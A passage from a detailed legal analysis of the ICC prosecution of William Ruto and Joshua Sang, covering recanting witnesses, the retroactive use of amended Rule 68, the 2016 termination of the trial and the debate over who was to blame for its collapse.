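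The conclusion seems right, but implied powers are a weak basis for it, because a court can describe almost any useful power as necessary, and the drafters presumably chose the word "voluntary" for a reason. Ruto and Sang appealed, and on 9 October 2014 the appeals judges upheld the summonses based on the wording of the treaty. They held that Article 64(6)(b) allows trial judges to compel a witness, and that another part of Article 93, on taking evidence, allows the court to ask a state to make someone testify on that state's territory or by video link. "Voluntary" still has some meaning on this reading, since a witness can refuse to travel to The Hague.

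By then P-0495 and P-0516 had already testified.

Serving a summons also required finding the witness, so the court was asking a government led by Kenyatta and Ruto to locate people who were supposed to testify against Ruto. This probably revealed little about witnesses who had already sent in affidavits withdrawing from the case, but it was a serious danger to anyone in hiding. A summons might have protected some frightened witnesses by letting them tell their neighbours they had no choice but to testify, though nothing public suggests that this happened in Kenya.

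Some witnesses did not appear even when summoned. P-0397 never came, and another man, Witness 727, did not appear on 23 March 2015 as the judges had ordered. His lawyer said he had gone into hiding because he feared for his life if he testified, according to International Justice Monitor's *ICC Admits Statements of Five Witnesses as Evidence Against Ruto and Sang*.

### Hostile witnesses

At least four witnesses testified by video link under court orders, and each disowned all or part of an earlier statement. The judges declared them hostile. Lawyers normally have to ask their own witnesses neutral questions and may not attack the answers, but they can cross-examine a hostile witness, suggesting answers and confronting him with what he said before.

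Questioning a witness about his earlier statement was of limited use to the prosecution. Suppose a man told investigators that he had heard Ruto plan attacks at a meeting, and then testified that he had never been there. The prosecution could use his statement to show that he was unreliable, but not to prove that the meeting took place. For that, the judges would have to admit it "for the truth of its contents", which needs a separate legal basis. Without that basis, even if the judges disbelieved his recantation, they would have no evidence from him about the meeting.

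Three of the hostile witnesses, P-0495, P-0516 and P-0604, also received partial immunity. International Justice Monitor reported that they would not face charges for bribing or intimidating other witnesses if they told the judges everything they knew about interference. The judges heard this part of their evidence entirely in private. The immunity did not cover perjury, so a witness could safely admit that he had helped to corrupt someone else but risked prosecution if he admitted that he had just lied in court.

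### Why a statement is not enough

Criminal courts prefer live testimony to written statements. Investigators for one side choose what to ask and often write down the answers in their own words. When a statement replaces testimony, the defence cannot ask the witness how far away he was standing, who else was in the room or who paid for his journey. A witness in court also promises to tell the truth and can be prosecuted for lying, and the judges can watch him answer.

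Article 69(2) of the Rome Statute makes live testimony the rule, which ICC judges call the "principle of orality". Rule 68 of the court's procedural rules contains the main exceptions. Its original version allowed recorded testimony from a witness who was absent from the trial only if both the prosecution and the defence had been able to question him during the recording. If the witness was present, his earlier recorded testimony could be used only if he did not object and both sides and the judges could question him about it. This was little help against bribery or threats, because investigators had usually interviewed their witnesses without the defence, and a witness who had changed sides could object.

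On 27 November 2013 the Assembly of States Parties replaced the rule. Fairlie (2017), in *Problem of Witness Statements*, counts this among the first amendments the Assembly ever made to the court's rules of procedure and evidence. The stated aim was to shorten trials, and the drafters borrowed from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The new version added three situations in which judges could admit a statement that the defence had never tested:

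- evidence about the crimes themselves rather than the accused's own acts;
- statements by people who have died, are presumed dead or cannot testify because of obstacles that reasonable efforts will not overcome;
- statements by people who have suffered interference.

For the last of these, Rule 68(2)(d) sets five conditions:

1. The witness did not attend, or attended but failed to give evidence about something important in the earlier statement.
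2. Improper interference materially influenced that failure.
3. The side offering the statement made reasonable efforts to bring the witness to court or, once there, to obtain everything he knew.
4. Admitting the statement best serves the interests of justice.
5. The statement shows sufficient signs of reliability.

The rule covers pressure on a person's economic interests, so a bribe counts as well as a threat. If the statement describes what the accused personally did, judges may treat that as a reason to exclude some or all of it, but they do not have to.

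The amendment fitted the prosecution's problem in the Kenya cases almost exactly, but it came eleven weeks after the trial of Ruto and Sang had opened.

### The decision of 19 August 2015

In April 2015 the prosecution asked the judges to admit the earlier statements of six witnesses, five who had recanted in court and one who had disappeared. Marschner's figure of six is more convincing than the 16 requests reported by International Justice Monitor, partly because Judge Eboe-Osuji also described one disappearance and "the recantation of the rest". The figure of 16 may come from the prosecution's complaint that 16 of its original 42 witnesses had withdrawn.

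Prosecutors argued that the recanting witnesses seemed to follow a "common script". They took back the most damaging parts of their statements, spoke well of the accused, and nearly all blamed someone else for the lies they said they had originally told. The defence replied that the witnesses had also had opportunities to collude before giving their original statements. The similarities suggest coordination, but they cannot show by themselves whether the original statements or the recantations were coordinated.

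The two sides also disagreed about how strong the proof of interference had to be. The defence wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, or at least something higher than a balance of probabilities. The judges refused, because they were deciding only whether to admit the statements and could decide later how much to believe them. The rule requires judges to be "satisfied", which they took to mean having "evidence of sufficient specificity and probative value", without tying this to a percentage or a familiar standard of proof.

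The public decision omits the witnesses' pseudonyms and much of the evidence about them. Marschner's account still makes it possible to follow most of the findings:

| Witness, in the order of the decision | Testimony at trial | Finding on interference | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disowned central parts of the statement | Money, threats or both influenced the witness | Admitted |
| 2 | Differed extensively from the statement | Money, threats or both influenced the witness | Admitted |
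| 3 | Called the statement false | Not established | Refused |
| 4 | Said someone else had prepared it, and that the witness signed in return for benefits including a chance to live abroad | Established, partly from similarities with the other witnesses | Admitted |
| 5 | Disowned central parts of the statement | Established, but the public reasons are sparse | Admitted |
| 6 | Never appeared | Not required, because the witness was untraceable | Admitted |

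The refusal shows that the judges did not treat every recantation as proof of tampering. For that witness, they had a signed affidavit, the courtroom testimony and the way the witness had broken off contact, but they found this evidence insufficient.

The defence argued that the other recanting witnesses had not "failed to give evidence", because they had answered the questions, even if their answers differed from their earlier statements. The judges thought it would make no sense to admit a witness's statement if threats had frightened them into silence but exclude it if the same threats had frightened them into lying. They were also satisfied with the prosecution's efforts to obtain the facts, since both sides had questioned the witnesses at length.

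The judges did not require proof that Ruto or Sang was behind the interference. They treated the lack of a proven link as relevant to the interests of justice, but gave more weight to what looked like a systematic attempt to wreck the trial.

The reliability test was mostly formal. The judges looked for signatures, the presence of an interpreter, and a declaration that the contents were true to the best of the witness's knowledge. Capital FM (2015), a Kenyan broadcaster, reported that the defence objected because the statements were unsworn and in English, while the witnesses testified mainly in Swahili. The judges did not consider an oath essential, and they noted that one witness who testified mainly in Swahili could follow English and had answered some questions in it. These checks are good evidence that a witness gave a statement but weak evidence that it is true, and the judges left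 most of the question of truth for the final judgment.

The judges admitted the missing witness's statement under the separate rule for unavailable people. Prosecutors had tried to trace the witness with help from Kenya and another country. The defence had never questioned the witness, and the judges said they would take this into account when weighing the statement.

In *Partly Concurring Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, Eboe-Osuji (2015) agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought "testimony" meant a statement under oath or solemn affirmation, and that neither version of Rule 68 therefore covered investigators' interviews. He would have admitted all six statements under Article 69(3), which lets judges request all evidence they consider necessary to determine the truth. However, he would have limited the recanting witnesses' statements to the parts already in the record for judging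 their credibility.

Eboe-Osuji also criticised the prosecution for attaching another 1,669 pages about witness tampering when the judges already had 288. His criticism had merit, because Ruto and Sang were not charged with tampering in that trial, and arguments about a bribery scheme they had not been accused of running could easily have dominated it.

### What states thought they had agreed

The trial judges allowed an appeal on 10 September 2015. On the same day, Bensouda gave notice that she had closed her case, according to The Standard's *ICC allows DP William Ruto to appeal ruling on witnesses*. She had therefore finished presenting her evidence while it was still uncertain whether some of its most important parts could be used.

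Part of the appeal concerned the November 2013 negotiations over the new Rule 68. Kenya maintained that senior court officials and several delegations had promised that the rule would not apply to the Kenyan cases. The defence said such concessions had allowed Kenya to join the consensus. The prosecutor denied making any promise.

The African Union took Kenya's side as an amicus curiae, an outsider whom judges allow to make submissions. Kenya, Namibia and Uganda also asked to be heard, but the appeals judges thought they would only repeat the African Union's points. The appeals judges summarised its case in the International Criminal Court's *The Prosecutor v. William Samoei Ruto and Joshua Arap Sang* (2016). It argued that:

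- a promise by the prosecutor or another official would bind the court as a matter of good faith;
- Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had told the Assembly that the amendment would not apply retroactively, and no other state had objected;
- the chair of the working group on the amendment had assured states that it would not apply retroactively to disadvantage the accused.

The appeals judges rejected this part of the appeal. Neither the rule nor the resolution adopting it excluded the Kenyan cases or pending cases in general, and states could easily have added such an exclusion. Nobody had produced specific evidence of a promise, and the judges would not treat other governments' silence as agreement. In November 2015, while the appeal was pending, the Assembly "reaffirmed its understanding" that the rule would not apply retroactively. Sang's lawyers sent this statement to the judges, who called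 it irrelevant because it did not change the rule.

Kenya's account is somewhat plausible, since it had little reason to accept, without reassurance, a rule that prosecutors might use against its deputy president. But diplomats can leave a meeting with different ideas of what they agreed, especially when the wording is as vague as "retroactively". If private assurances could decide a case, defendants with friendly governments would also have an advantage that nobody else could check.

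### The reversal

The appeals judges nevertheless ruled unanimously for Ruto and Sang on 12 February 2016. Article 51(4) of the Rome Statute says that amendments to the rules "shall not be applied retroactively to the detriment of" the accused. The November 2013 resolution had repeated this protection.

The trial judges had found that the prosecution was not applying the new rule retroactively, because it was making a new request and not taking away anything the defence had already won. They also thought the rule was neutral, since either side could use it. The appeals judges disagreed on both points.

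The judges chose the start of the trial as the date for deciding whether the rule was retroactive. The accused were entitled to know at that point how the prosecution could introduce evidence, and the amendment changed this during the trial.

To decide whether the amendment was detrimental to the accused, the appeals judges compared what the prosecution could do before and after it. None of the five statements would have qualified under the old rule, but under the new one the trial judges could use all of them to convict. It did not matter that the defence could in theory use the new rule too. The appeals judges read "detriment" as any disadvantage that worsened the accused's overall position, even if it did not violate a specific right.

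The judges also held that the defence had not had a proper chance to test the accusations. When a prosecution witness withdraws an accusation, a defence lawyer will not persuade him to repeat it just so that the lawyer can attack it. The defence had been able to question the recanting witnesses, but the judges did not consider this "meaningful cross-examination".

As a fallback, prosecutors argued that the statements would have been admissible even without the amendment, under the general evidence provisions in Article 69. The appeals judges replied that a party could not use general provisions to avoid Rule 68's conditions. They declined to speculate about Article 69(3), Eboe-Osuji's preferred basis, because the prosecution had not included it in its alternative request. They also did not decide whether the evidence of interference was strong enough, because the retroactivity point had settled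 the appeal.

After the reversal, the trial judges could still use statements already in evidence to assess the witnesses' credibility, but not as proof of the violence or of who had planned it. They ended the case less than two months later.

### Whether the reversal was right

The prosecution's best argument was that excluding the statements rewarded the people who had corrupted the witnesses. Defendants have no legitimate interest in a bribe succeeding. Prosecutors had also disclosed the statements in January 2013, so the defence had years to investigate them and knew which accusations it had to answer.

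But nobody had shown that Ruto or Sang was involved in the bribery. Some national courts hold that a defendant who silences a witness loses the right to object to that witness's statement. That seems fair when the defendant is responsible, but it is much harder to justify when others may have acted without his knowledge, even if they wanted to help him.

The evidence was also the kind that most needed testing. In an earlier case, the appeals judges had advised caution before admitting recorded testimony, and suggested asking whether it was background information, whether the parties disputed it and whether other evidence supported it. Here the parties disputed whether the accused were linked to the crimes, and according to Sang's defence, three of the six statements came from central witnesses or witnesses who made that link.

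The appeals judges seem to have been right about retroactivity. The prosecution wanted the statements because the new rule improved its position, and Article 51(4) forbids applying such a change retroactively when it harms the accused. The trial judges' idea of neutrality was too abstract, because even if both sides may use a rule allowing untested witness statements, the side that has to prove guilt will usually gain more from it.

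The appeals judges' remarks about cross-examination are more troublesome. If a recantation always prevents meaningful questioning, the amended rule is unfair to every defendant, regardless of when the trial started. The judges did not go that far, but they said the problem remained even if the defence knew that the prosecution might later ask to use the statement. Judges in later trials still had to decide how to apply a rule that states had clearly written for corrupted witnesses.

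### The rule in Gicheru's trial and afterwards

The retroactivity problem did not arise for Gicheru, whose trial opened in 2022. Prosecutors wanted to use an earlier interview with P-0495. They had been unable to find him after his 2014 testimony until he contacted them in late 2021. In a new interview he largely stood by what he had told the court in 2014, and his lawyer said he was "unlikely" to testify against Gicheru.

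Judge Miatta Maria Samba refused the request in the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the Prosecution's Request to Admit Prior Recorded Testimony* (14 December 2021). She accepted that Rule 68(2)(d) could apply in a tampering trial, and that admitting a statement did not require a finding that Gicheru himself had interfered. But the prosecution had not asked for a summons, arguing that it would be pointless because P-0495 would only recant again. Samba replied that a witness who failed to give evidence in one case might still give it in another. The rule was largely a last resort, and prosecutors could not use it to avoid calling an inconvenient witness.

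This requirement seems sensible, even though P-0495 had repeated his position only weeks before. If prosecutors could submit a witness's statement because they predicted he would be hostile, they could avoid calling the witnesses whom the defence most wanted to question. P-0495 had also changed his behaviour before, when he got back in touch.

The prosecution could not find P-0397. In the International Criminal Court's *Prosecution application for the introduction of prior recorded testimony of Witness P-0397* (2021), prosecutors offered his 2012 statement about the violence only to show that he had been a witness against Ruto. They relied on the audio recording of his January 2014 interview to prove the bribery allegations. During that interview, he had made the recorded calls to Gicheru and Yebei at investigators' request. Prosecutors argued that he was unlikely to have agreed to make the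 calls if he had invented the story, since either man could have contradicted him. Because Gicheru died, no trial judge decided how much the recordings proved.

The appeals judges considered recanting witnesses again in the trial of Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, who was charged over militia attacks in the Central African Republic. Investigators had interviewed a witness known as P-1847 in 2017 and 2020. He testified over three days in March 2021 and departed significantly from his statements on the second and third days. The trial judges at first refused to admit the earlier statements as prior inconsistent statements, but admitted them under Rule 68(2)(d) in October 2023.

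Ngaïssona's lawyers argued that a witness "fails" to give evidence only by staying silent, much as the defence had argued in the Kenyan case. The trial judges rejected this, citing the 2015 decision on Ruto and Sang, as prosecutors noted in a filing at the International Criminal Court. The appeals judges agreed with the trial judges on 20 May 2024, in *The Prosecutor v. Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona* (2024). They held that the rule covers both silence and recantation, and that it exists to counter interference and help judges find the truth. They also confirmed that judges can admit a statement even if it describes the accused's own acts.

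The trial judges had refused to recall P-1847 because they thought the defence had already had enough opportunity to question him. This is hard to reconcile with the appeals judges' 2016 remarks. Those remarks concerned the disadvantage of changing the rules during a trial, which may explain the different outcome. But in either case, a lawyer facing a recanting witness has the same reason not to revive the accusation.

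In a companion judgment, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges held that a reluctant witness can still count as unavailable if other circumstances prevent testimony and reasonable efforts cannot overcome them. If prosecutors have tried to get a lost witness into court, they now have a much better chance of using that witness's evidence than they had in the Kenya cases.

### Taking a statement that can survive a recantation

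How investigators record the first interview matters because no one yet knows whether the witness will change sides. A signed statement may satisfy the formal test, but the witness can later claim, as P-0495 did, that an investigator wrote it for him. A complete audio or video recording in the language he speaks best would answer most of that claim. Ruto's lawyers complained that the prosecution had made no audio or video recordings of the interviews it wanted to use in 2015. The statement should also list those present, identify the interpreter, and include the witness's declaration that it is true, preferably under oath.

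Investigators should ask early about money and relocation. If a witness has received expenses or hopes to move abroad, they should record what anyone offered him, when and why. If they leave this out, he can more easily claim later that the prosecution bought his story.

A witness's statement needs details that other evidence can confirm if he withdraws. "Ruto planned the attacks at a meeting" would then be of little use, but the date, the route the witness took, the people he sat with and the phone he used might lead investigators to records or other witnesses. They need to follow these leads immediately, while he is still willing to explain them. The statement should also separate what he saw from what others told him, because judges will give hearsay less weight, especially if they cannot ask him where it came from.

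An earlier statement is safest to rely on when the defence has already tested it. Article 56 lets pre-trial judges arrange for a witness to testify early if he may be unavailable at trial, with a lawyer present to protect the defence's interests. Even the old Rule 68 allowed evidence taken this way. Given the early warnings about intimidation in Kenya, prosecutors had reason to consider early testimony for the few witnesses who could describe the planning meetings. But a proper cross-examination would probably have revealed who those witnesses were years before the trial, and the court would first have had to find them somewhere safe to live.

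## The end of the Ruto and Sang trial and the dispute over its cause

On 5 April 2016, less than eight weeks after the appeals judges excluded the disputed statements, the trial judges ended the case against Ruto and Sang by voting two to one to vacate the charges. They had sat for 157 days and heard 30 prosecution witnesses, two of them experts, according to the ICC's *Ruto and Sang case* (2016). The defence had not yet presented its case. Each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion, and the two who voted to end the trial disagreed about what should follow.

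### The test for stopping a trial halfway

Both defence teams had asked the judges to rule that there was no case to answer. The Rome Statute does not mention such rulings, and nobody had asked the ICC for one before. The two sides had agreed earlier in the trial that the judges could make one. In the ICC's *Decision No. 5 on the Conduct of Trial Proceedings* (2014), all three judges defined the test as whether the prosecution had presented evidence that, if accepted, could lead a reasonable trial chamber to convict.

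The words "if accepted" mean that judges at this stage normally assume a witness is telling the truth. If a witness says he saw the accused hand out money, and the defence shows that he bears a grudge, the judges normally wait until the verdict to weigh the grudge. They disregard his evidence at this stage only if no reasonable judge could believe it.

In November 2015 the prosecution argued that it could pass this test even without the disputed statements. When it could no longer use them three months later, it told the trial judges that it had nothing to add.

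### Fremr: too little evidence

In the ICC's April 2016 decision, Judge Robert Fremr reviewed the evidence, and Presiding Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji adopted his review. Fremr began with the "Network" that Ruto had allegedly headed, because the whole case depended on it. Without such a group, the prosecution had shown neither the organisational policy that a crime against humanity requires nor a common plan for Ruto and Sang to join. The name seemed to be the prosecution's own invention. Prosecutors had also changed the list of members since the start of the case and stopped claiming that the group had a military-style command.

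The prosecutors had little direct evidence of the Network, so they asked the judges to infer that it existed from five things, all of which Judge Fremr rejected: three planning meetings at Ruto's house, the training of young Kalenjin men, the purchase of weapons, similarities between the attacks, and a ceremony held afterwards to cleanse the attackers.

All the evidence about the planning meetings had come from the statements of P-0397, P-0495 and P-0604, so none of it was left. Both sides agreed that Ruto had held some meetings at the house, but he was a politician in the middle of an election campaign.

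P-0800 was the only remaining witness on the training. He first testified that young men had told him about a three-week camp when they came home. Under cross-examination he admitted that his information came from a report by P-0495, who had not been at the camp either and had heard about it from someone else.

The most damaging evidence on weapons came from P-0356. He testified that he had arranged the purchase of 12 AK-47 rifles and 70 pistols, delivered on 31 December 2007, and had spoken to Ruto by telephone shortly before the handover. Fremr saw no obvious reason why Ruto would turn to P-0356, a village tractor driver, for guns. Nobody else confirmed P-0356's story, and he had left the call with Ruto out of an earlier account to a non-governmental organisation. He also remembered listening to Kibaki's swearing-in during the deal, although the ceremony had taken place the day before.

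Fremr also looked at the records of one of the area's main hospitals, where gunshots had caused 14 per cent of the injuries and arrows 6 per cent. Staff had identified none of the people who died of gunshot wounds as Kikuyu. Hospital records leave out many people who died before they could reach a doctor, which weakens this evidence.

Several witnesses had seen lorries carrying young men, some of them armed, or had heard cries before an attack. Fremr replied that police and fleeing Kikuyu used lorries too, and that some of the cries may have been calls for help. One witness described the clothes, weapons and language of passengers on a lorry about two kilometres away. Fremr accepted that lorries had brought attackers to one place, Yamumbi, but saw no adequate proof that Ruto's group had sent them.

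Only P-0800 described the cleansing ceremony. He said about 3,000 people attended it in May 2008 and received 300 shillings each from money Ruto had sent. Fremr thought it implausible that nobody else had reported such a large event while Kenya's human rights commission was investigating the violence.

Fremr was also struck that the prosecution had produced no recording or press report of the speeches in which Ruto and Sang allegedly called for violence, even though journalists had followed the campaign closely, some of the listeners supported the rival party, and Sang had allegedly spoken on the radio. The prosecution relied on what listeners remembered. One recalled Ruto talking about "removing grass" and about doing "the work" when the day came. Another recalled Sang praising "good work" in the city of Kisumu. Fremr reasoned that if the language was coded, judges needed the exact words,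 because the listeners might have misunderstood them.

He accepted that a reasonable court could find that Ruto had denigrated the Kikuyu in public and spoken of expelling them from the Rift Valley as a political goal. But he found too little evidence that Ruto had asked anyone to commit crimes to achieve it.

Fremr would normally have acquitted both men. He called the interference disturbing but did not think it had made the trial void. But he agreed to vacate the charges so that prosecutors could bring them again if new evidence appeared. He wrote that nobody had shown that the accused were involved in the interference, but that they "did profit" from it through the loss of key witnesses. In a less hostile climate, the prosecution might have found other evidence, possibly including evidence that the accused were innocent.

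### Eboe-Osuji: a mistrial

Eboe-Osuji agreed that the evidence was weak but could not tell whether no better evidence existed or whether bribery and fear had kept it from the court. Judges who acquit someone halfway through a trial assume that prosecutors were free to investigate and witnesses free to speak, and he was not willing to assume that here.

He relied on the evidence of bribery that the judges had examined in 2015, and on the Kenyan government's campaign against the trial, which he thought was likely to frighten witnesses whether or not anyone intended it to. He did not think it mattered that nothing linked Ruto or Sang to either. A link might have led him to favour a harsher outcome, because an accused person who corrupts witnesses may do so out of a sense of guilt. He thought an acquittal would reward whoever had interfered and encourage others to do the same.

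Eboe-Osuji's solution was to declare a mistrial, which in the United States and elsewhere means ending a trial without a verdict, often so that a new one can begin. The Rome Statute does not provide for this. He derived the power from the judges' duty under Article 64(2) to ensure a fair trial, which he thought they owed to the prosecution and the victims as well as the accused. He also relied on implied powers and on *United States v Perez*, an 1824 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed judges to discharge a jury when there was a "manifest necessity" to do so. He pointed out that when a jury cannot agree, the defendant may face a second trial even though the defendant did not cause the disagreement.

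Only Eboe-Osuji declared a mistrial in the Ruto case. The formal order that ended the case does not contain the word, though commentators sometimes describe the outcome that way.

### Herrera Carbuccia: the trial should continue

Judge Olga Herrera Carbuccia (2016), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herrera Carbuccia*, argued that her colleagues had abandoned the test all three had adopted in 2014. Under that test, they were supposed to decide whether evidence existed and leave its strength for the verdict. The defence had never sought to appeal the test. She also warned that if appeals judges overturned the ruling and sent the case back, the same trial judges would have to resume the trial after declaring that they did not believe the witnesses.

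She also objected to judging each piece of evidence separately. Borrowing from a textbook on international criminal evidence, she compared circumstantial evidence to a rope, in which several weak cords can bear a weight together, rather than a chain, which fails when one link breaks.

She also did not think everything depended on the Network, which was only the prosecution's theory. The judges had to decide whether some group had planned the attacks with a degree of coordination, and she found evidence that one had. The Kalenjin community had made Ruto its spokesman, and elders had administered oaths to young men who later took part. Attackers in different places had often dressed alike, carried similar weapons, set up roadblocks and followed people who knew which properties belonged to PNU supporters. There was also evidence that Ruto and others had organised and paid for weapons.

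Finally, she noted that under Article 69(3) the judges could themselves have called for more evidence, including the excluded statements. Fremr knew of no evidence they could call for at that stage that would change the outcome.

Many of the pieces of evidence that Herrera Carbuccia weighed together came from P-0356, P-0658 and P-0800, three witnesses whom Fremr did not trust. The two judges therefore disagreed mainly about how far they could consider credibility before the defence had presented its case. Her argument fits the wording of the 2014 test better. Fremr thought he had followed the test, but he also required the prosecution's inferences to be the only or most reasonable ones, which is close to what a court would require for a conviction.

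Still, the ICC's judges decide the facts themselves, without a jury. Once two of the three had concluded that they could not convict on this evidence, continuing the trial would probably have taken another year or more without changing the result.

### What vacating the charges meant

The court neither convicted nor acquitted Ruto and Sang, and they kept the presumption of innocence. Article 20 of the Rome Statute bars the court from trying people again for the same conduct only if it has already convicted or acquitted them, so prosecutors could still bring new charges at the ICC or in a national court. A new ICC case would have needed another confirmation of charges, and no time limit applied. But the ICC prosecution never brought a new case, and it closed its Kenya investigation in 2023.

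The ruling did not settle whether anyone had organised the violence. Fremr did not rule out that people had planned attacks locally. Eboe-Osuji warned that it would be a grave misunderstanding to cite the decision against the Waki Commission's finding that politicians and businessmen had organised violence.

The ruling ended any prospect of court-ordered reparations for the victims registered in the case, who numbered 954 according to Human Rights Watch (2016). On 1 July 2016 Fremr and Herrera Carbuccia held that they could not rule on reparations without a conviction, according to International Justice Monitor's *Judges Decline to Consider Reparation Request of Victims*. Eboe-Osuji dissented. He had argued in April that nobody disputed the harm, and that Kenya's government might owe the victims something whether or not a court convicted Ruto and Sang. President Kenyatta had announced a fund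 of 10 billion shillings for victims in March 2015, but Human Rights Watch found that the government had released none of the money a year later.

### The argument over the mistrial

Three days after the decision, the international law blog Opinio Juris published a long attack on it. *The Ruto Trial Chamber Invents the Mistrial Without Prejudice* accepted that the evidence was too weak for a conviction, but argued that the only lawful response was to acquit. The judges had said the same in 2014, when they adopted the test. They then chose a different outcome without letting either side argue whether they had the power to do so.

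The paper also accused Fremr of ignoring Article 20 because he disliked it. Fremr had called the article too strict, since countries such as England, Germany and the Netherlands sometimes allow a second prosecution when new evidence appears. But ICC judges have to apply the treaty as states wrote it. And a no-case motion concerns the evidence the prosecution presented, so what prosecutors might have found in a more cooperative country should not matter.

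The American precedents also gave Eboe-Osuji little support. He cited no case in which a judge had declared a mistrial over the defendant's objection because of the actions of unrelated third parties. The author pointed out that witnesses in American gang and drug trials are sometimes murdered, and that judges give the prosecution a second attempt only if they have evidence connecting the defendant to the murder. Governments whose leaders are on trial will also nearly always campaign against the court. If that rules out an acquittal, officials can almost never win one at the halfway stage, and the same rule would deny one to Sang, who was not in the government.

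Eboe-Osuji answered some of this in his opinion. The statute does not mention no-case rulings either, yet everyone accepted that the judges could make them. A trial can be unfair to the prosecution even when the accused has done nothing wrong. And if an acquittal is final, people who corrupt witnesses have a strong reason to make the case collapse before anyone identifies them.

His comparison with a divided jury is less persuasive. A jury that cannot agree has not found the evidence too weak, but two of the three judges in this case had. The defence won its argument but did not get the usual result. Karnavas, an international defence lawyer, later raised a related concern in a reply to another ICC judge. He defended the no-case procedure as "indispensable" and objected to any suggestion that judges might excuse a weak prosecution for the sake of victims.

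Van Tuyl and Marschner argued in *Mistakes, Misgivings, Mistrial?* that the form of the ending was far from a technicality and would affect the victims, the accused and perhaps future prosecutions for witness tampering.

The judges should at least have heard from both sides before choosing this outcome. A better solution would be for states to amend Article 20 so that the court could reopen an acquittal if strong new evidence appeared and somebody had corrupted the original witnesses. Defendants would then know the rule before their trial began. Some innocent people would still face the possibility of a second trial, so the new evidence would have to be substantial.

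### Did tampering end the case?

Bensouda (2016), in *Bensouda statement on terminated Ruto, Sang ICC cases*, wrote that the judges had endorsed the prosecution's position that witness interference and the "politicisation of the judicial process" had severely undermined the case. This was only partly true. Both majority judges had accepted that interference affected the case, but Fremr had also found many weaknesses that had little to do with it.

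Ruto's lawyer, Shyamala Alagendra, gave the opposite account in the Nation article *Ruto's lawyer, Shyamala Alagendra, reveals how Bensouda's case collapsed*. She wanted to "turn down the volume on witness interference" and noted that prosecutors had said they could manage without the excluded statements. This was an effective reply to Bensouda, though it may show only that the prosecution had overestimated the rest of its evidence.

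Fremr's review makes it possible to separate the two kinds of failure:

| Part of the case | Lost with the five excluded statements | Weak for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | All the evidence about them | Nothing else showed what was said |
| Training | Two of three witnesses | P-0800 had second-hand information and at first hid its source |
| Weapons | One of two accounts of a fundraiser | P-0356 contradicted himself, and P-0658 relied on hearsay about Ruto's donation |
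| Ruto's contact with attackers | Three witnesses | Others only guessed that "our leader" meant Ruto |
| Cleansing ceremony | Nothing | Only P-0800 described it |
| Sang's broadcasts | The main witness, P-0789 | No recordings |

Tampering is a good explanation for most of the losses in the middle column, which included the prosecution's only direct evidence of an overall plan. Losing that evidence was probably enough to end the case. Tampering also partly explains the problems with P-0800, who lost credibility by taking a bribe and helping to corrupt others.

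Witness intimidation does not explain the contradictions in P-0356's evidence or the missing recordings of Sang's programme. No public evidence suggests that anyone destroyed the recordings. The station may simply no longer have had them by the time the judges authorised the investigation, more than two years after the broadcasts.

Nor does tampering explain why P-0495's original statement did not mention the training camp that he had supposedly written a report about.

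### The experts who blamed the prosecutor

Bensouda asked three outside experts to review her office's work on Kenya, and they placed much of the blame on her predecessor, Luis Moreno Ocampo. All three had worked at other international tribunals: Brenda Hollis for Sierra Leone, Robert Reid for the former Yugoslavia and Dior Fall for Rwanda. *Experts throw Ocampo under the bus for collapse of Kenya cases* (Makokha, 2019) reported that the experts had interviewed 30 current and former staff. Bensouda published a five-page summary on 26 November 2019, more than 21 months after the experts finished, and kept another 90 pages confidential.

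The experts concentrated on the early years. They described Moreno Ocampo's approach as "target-based", meaning that he chose the suspects and his staff then had to fit the evidence to them. He set deadlines for reasons that had little to do with the evidence and reacted angrily to people who warned him that a case was weak. The office also put off investigations inside Kenya until after the confirmation hearings. By then, support for the court was falling and people were following its staff, which put anyone the staff met at risk.

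International Justice Monitor's *Experts Say OTP Did Not Follow the Evidence in Collapsed Kenya Cases* quotes experts who criticized how the prosecutor's office handled its witnesses. The office needed independent evidence to support them because most were insiders whose credibility was doubtful from the start, and because some had been relocated to the same places for long periods and could have influenced one another's accounts. The office was also slow to investigate the interference with witnesses when it began. The evidence could be thin, as in the case against Muthaura, where only one witness directly implicated him.

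Poor investigation explains much of the last column in the table and why losing a few witnesses did so much damage. It cannot explain why those witnesses changed their accounts. Even an excellent team would have needed insiders to describe what was said in a private house.

Moreno Ocampo protested that the experts had never interviewed him. He said the Kenya team's investigators and prosecutors had proposed the suspects, and the office's executive committee, which included Bensouda, had approved them under a 2003 policy of prosecuting those most responsible. He added that he had requested arrests for witness interference before he left in June 2012, and complained that the experts had not suggested how anyone could have controlled the interference during the trial.

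The experts should have interviewed him, especially if they were going to criticise his character. But his explanation of who proposed the suspects does not answer their main criticism, that the office settled on its suspects before it had enough evidence against them.

The problem also seems to have continued after his term. In 2019 two ICC judges acquitted Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Ivory Coast, and his ally Charles Blé Goudé before the defence had presented its case. They too criticised prosecutors for failing to follow the evidence, although the hearings to confirm the charges had taken place after Moreno Ocampo left. Herrera Carbuccia dissented again, on much the same grounds as in the Ruto case.

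Bensouda said that her office had made most of the recommended changes before it received the report. For example, a senior trial lawyer now led each case, whereas previously representatives of different divisions had to reach a consensus. She insisted that her office had "spared no effort" to save the Kenya cases, according to The Star's *ICC external review blames Ocampo for failed Kenyan cases* (2019). Human Rights Watch wanted a later, wider review of the court to assess whether her changes were enough.

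She did not accept the experts' advice on investigating witness interference, saying the office could not afford such investigations in every situation. She suggested asking states to prosecute tampering on their own territory. This might work in some countries, but probably not where the people who benefit from the tampering run the government.

Kenya's ambassador to the Netherlands, Lenayapa (2019), told the Assembly of States Parties that the review confirmed what Kenya had always said about the evidence and the choice of suspects. He did not mention that the experts had also accused Kenya's government of allowing interference and obstructing investigators. But his request for the full report was reasonable, because outsiders cannot check at least one serious accusation in the summary. The experts attributed a "pervasive" campaign of interference to "the suspects/accused", which is more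 than any court has found.

### Were the witnesses lying from the start?

After Bensouda published the experts' summary, Steven Kay repeated his claim that the witnesses against Kenyatta were liars. He said the case had been based on "hearsay, rumour and gossip" and that the prosecution should have known it.

In the Ruto trial, the best evidence for this view is the testimony of P-0658, who stayed with the prosecution. He had told investigators that he attended two events where incriminating things happened, and had drawn them plans of the places. In court he admitted that he had not been at either event, and he had never been to at least one of the places. A bribe from Ruto's supporters would not explain why he had told investigators a false story that incriminated Ruto.

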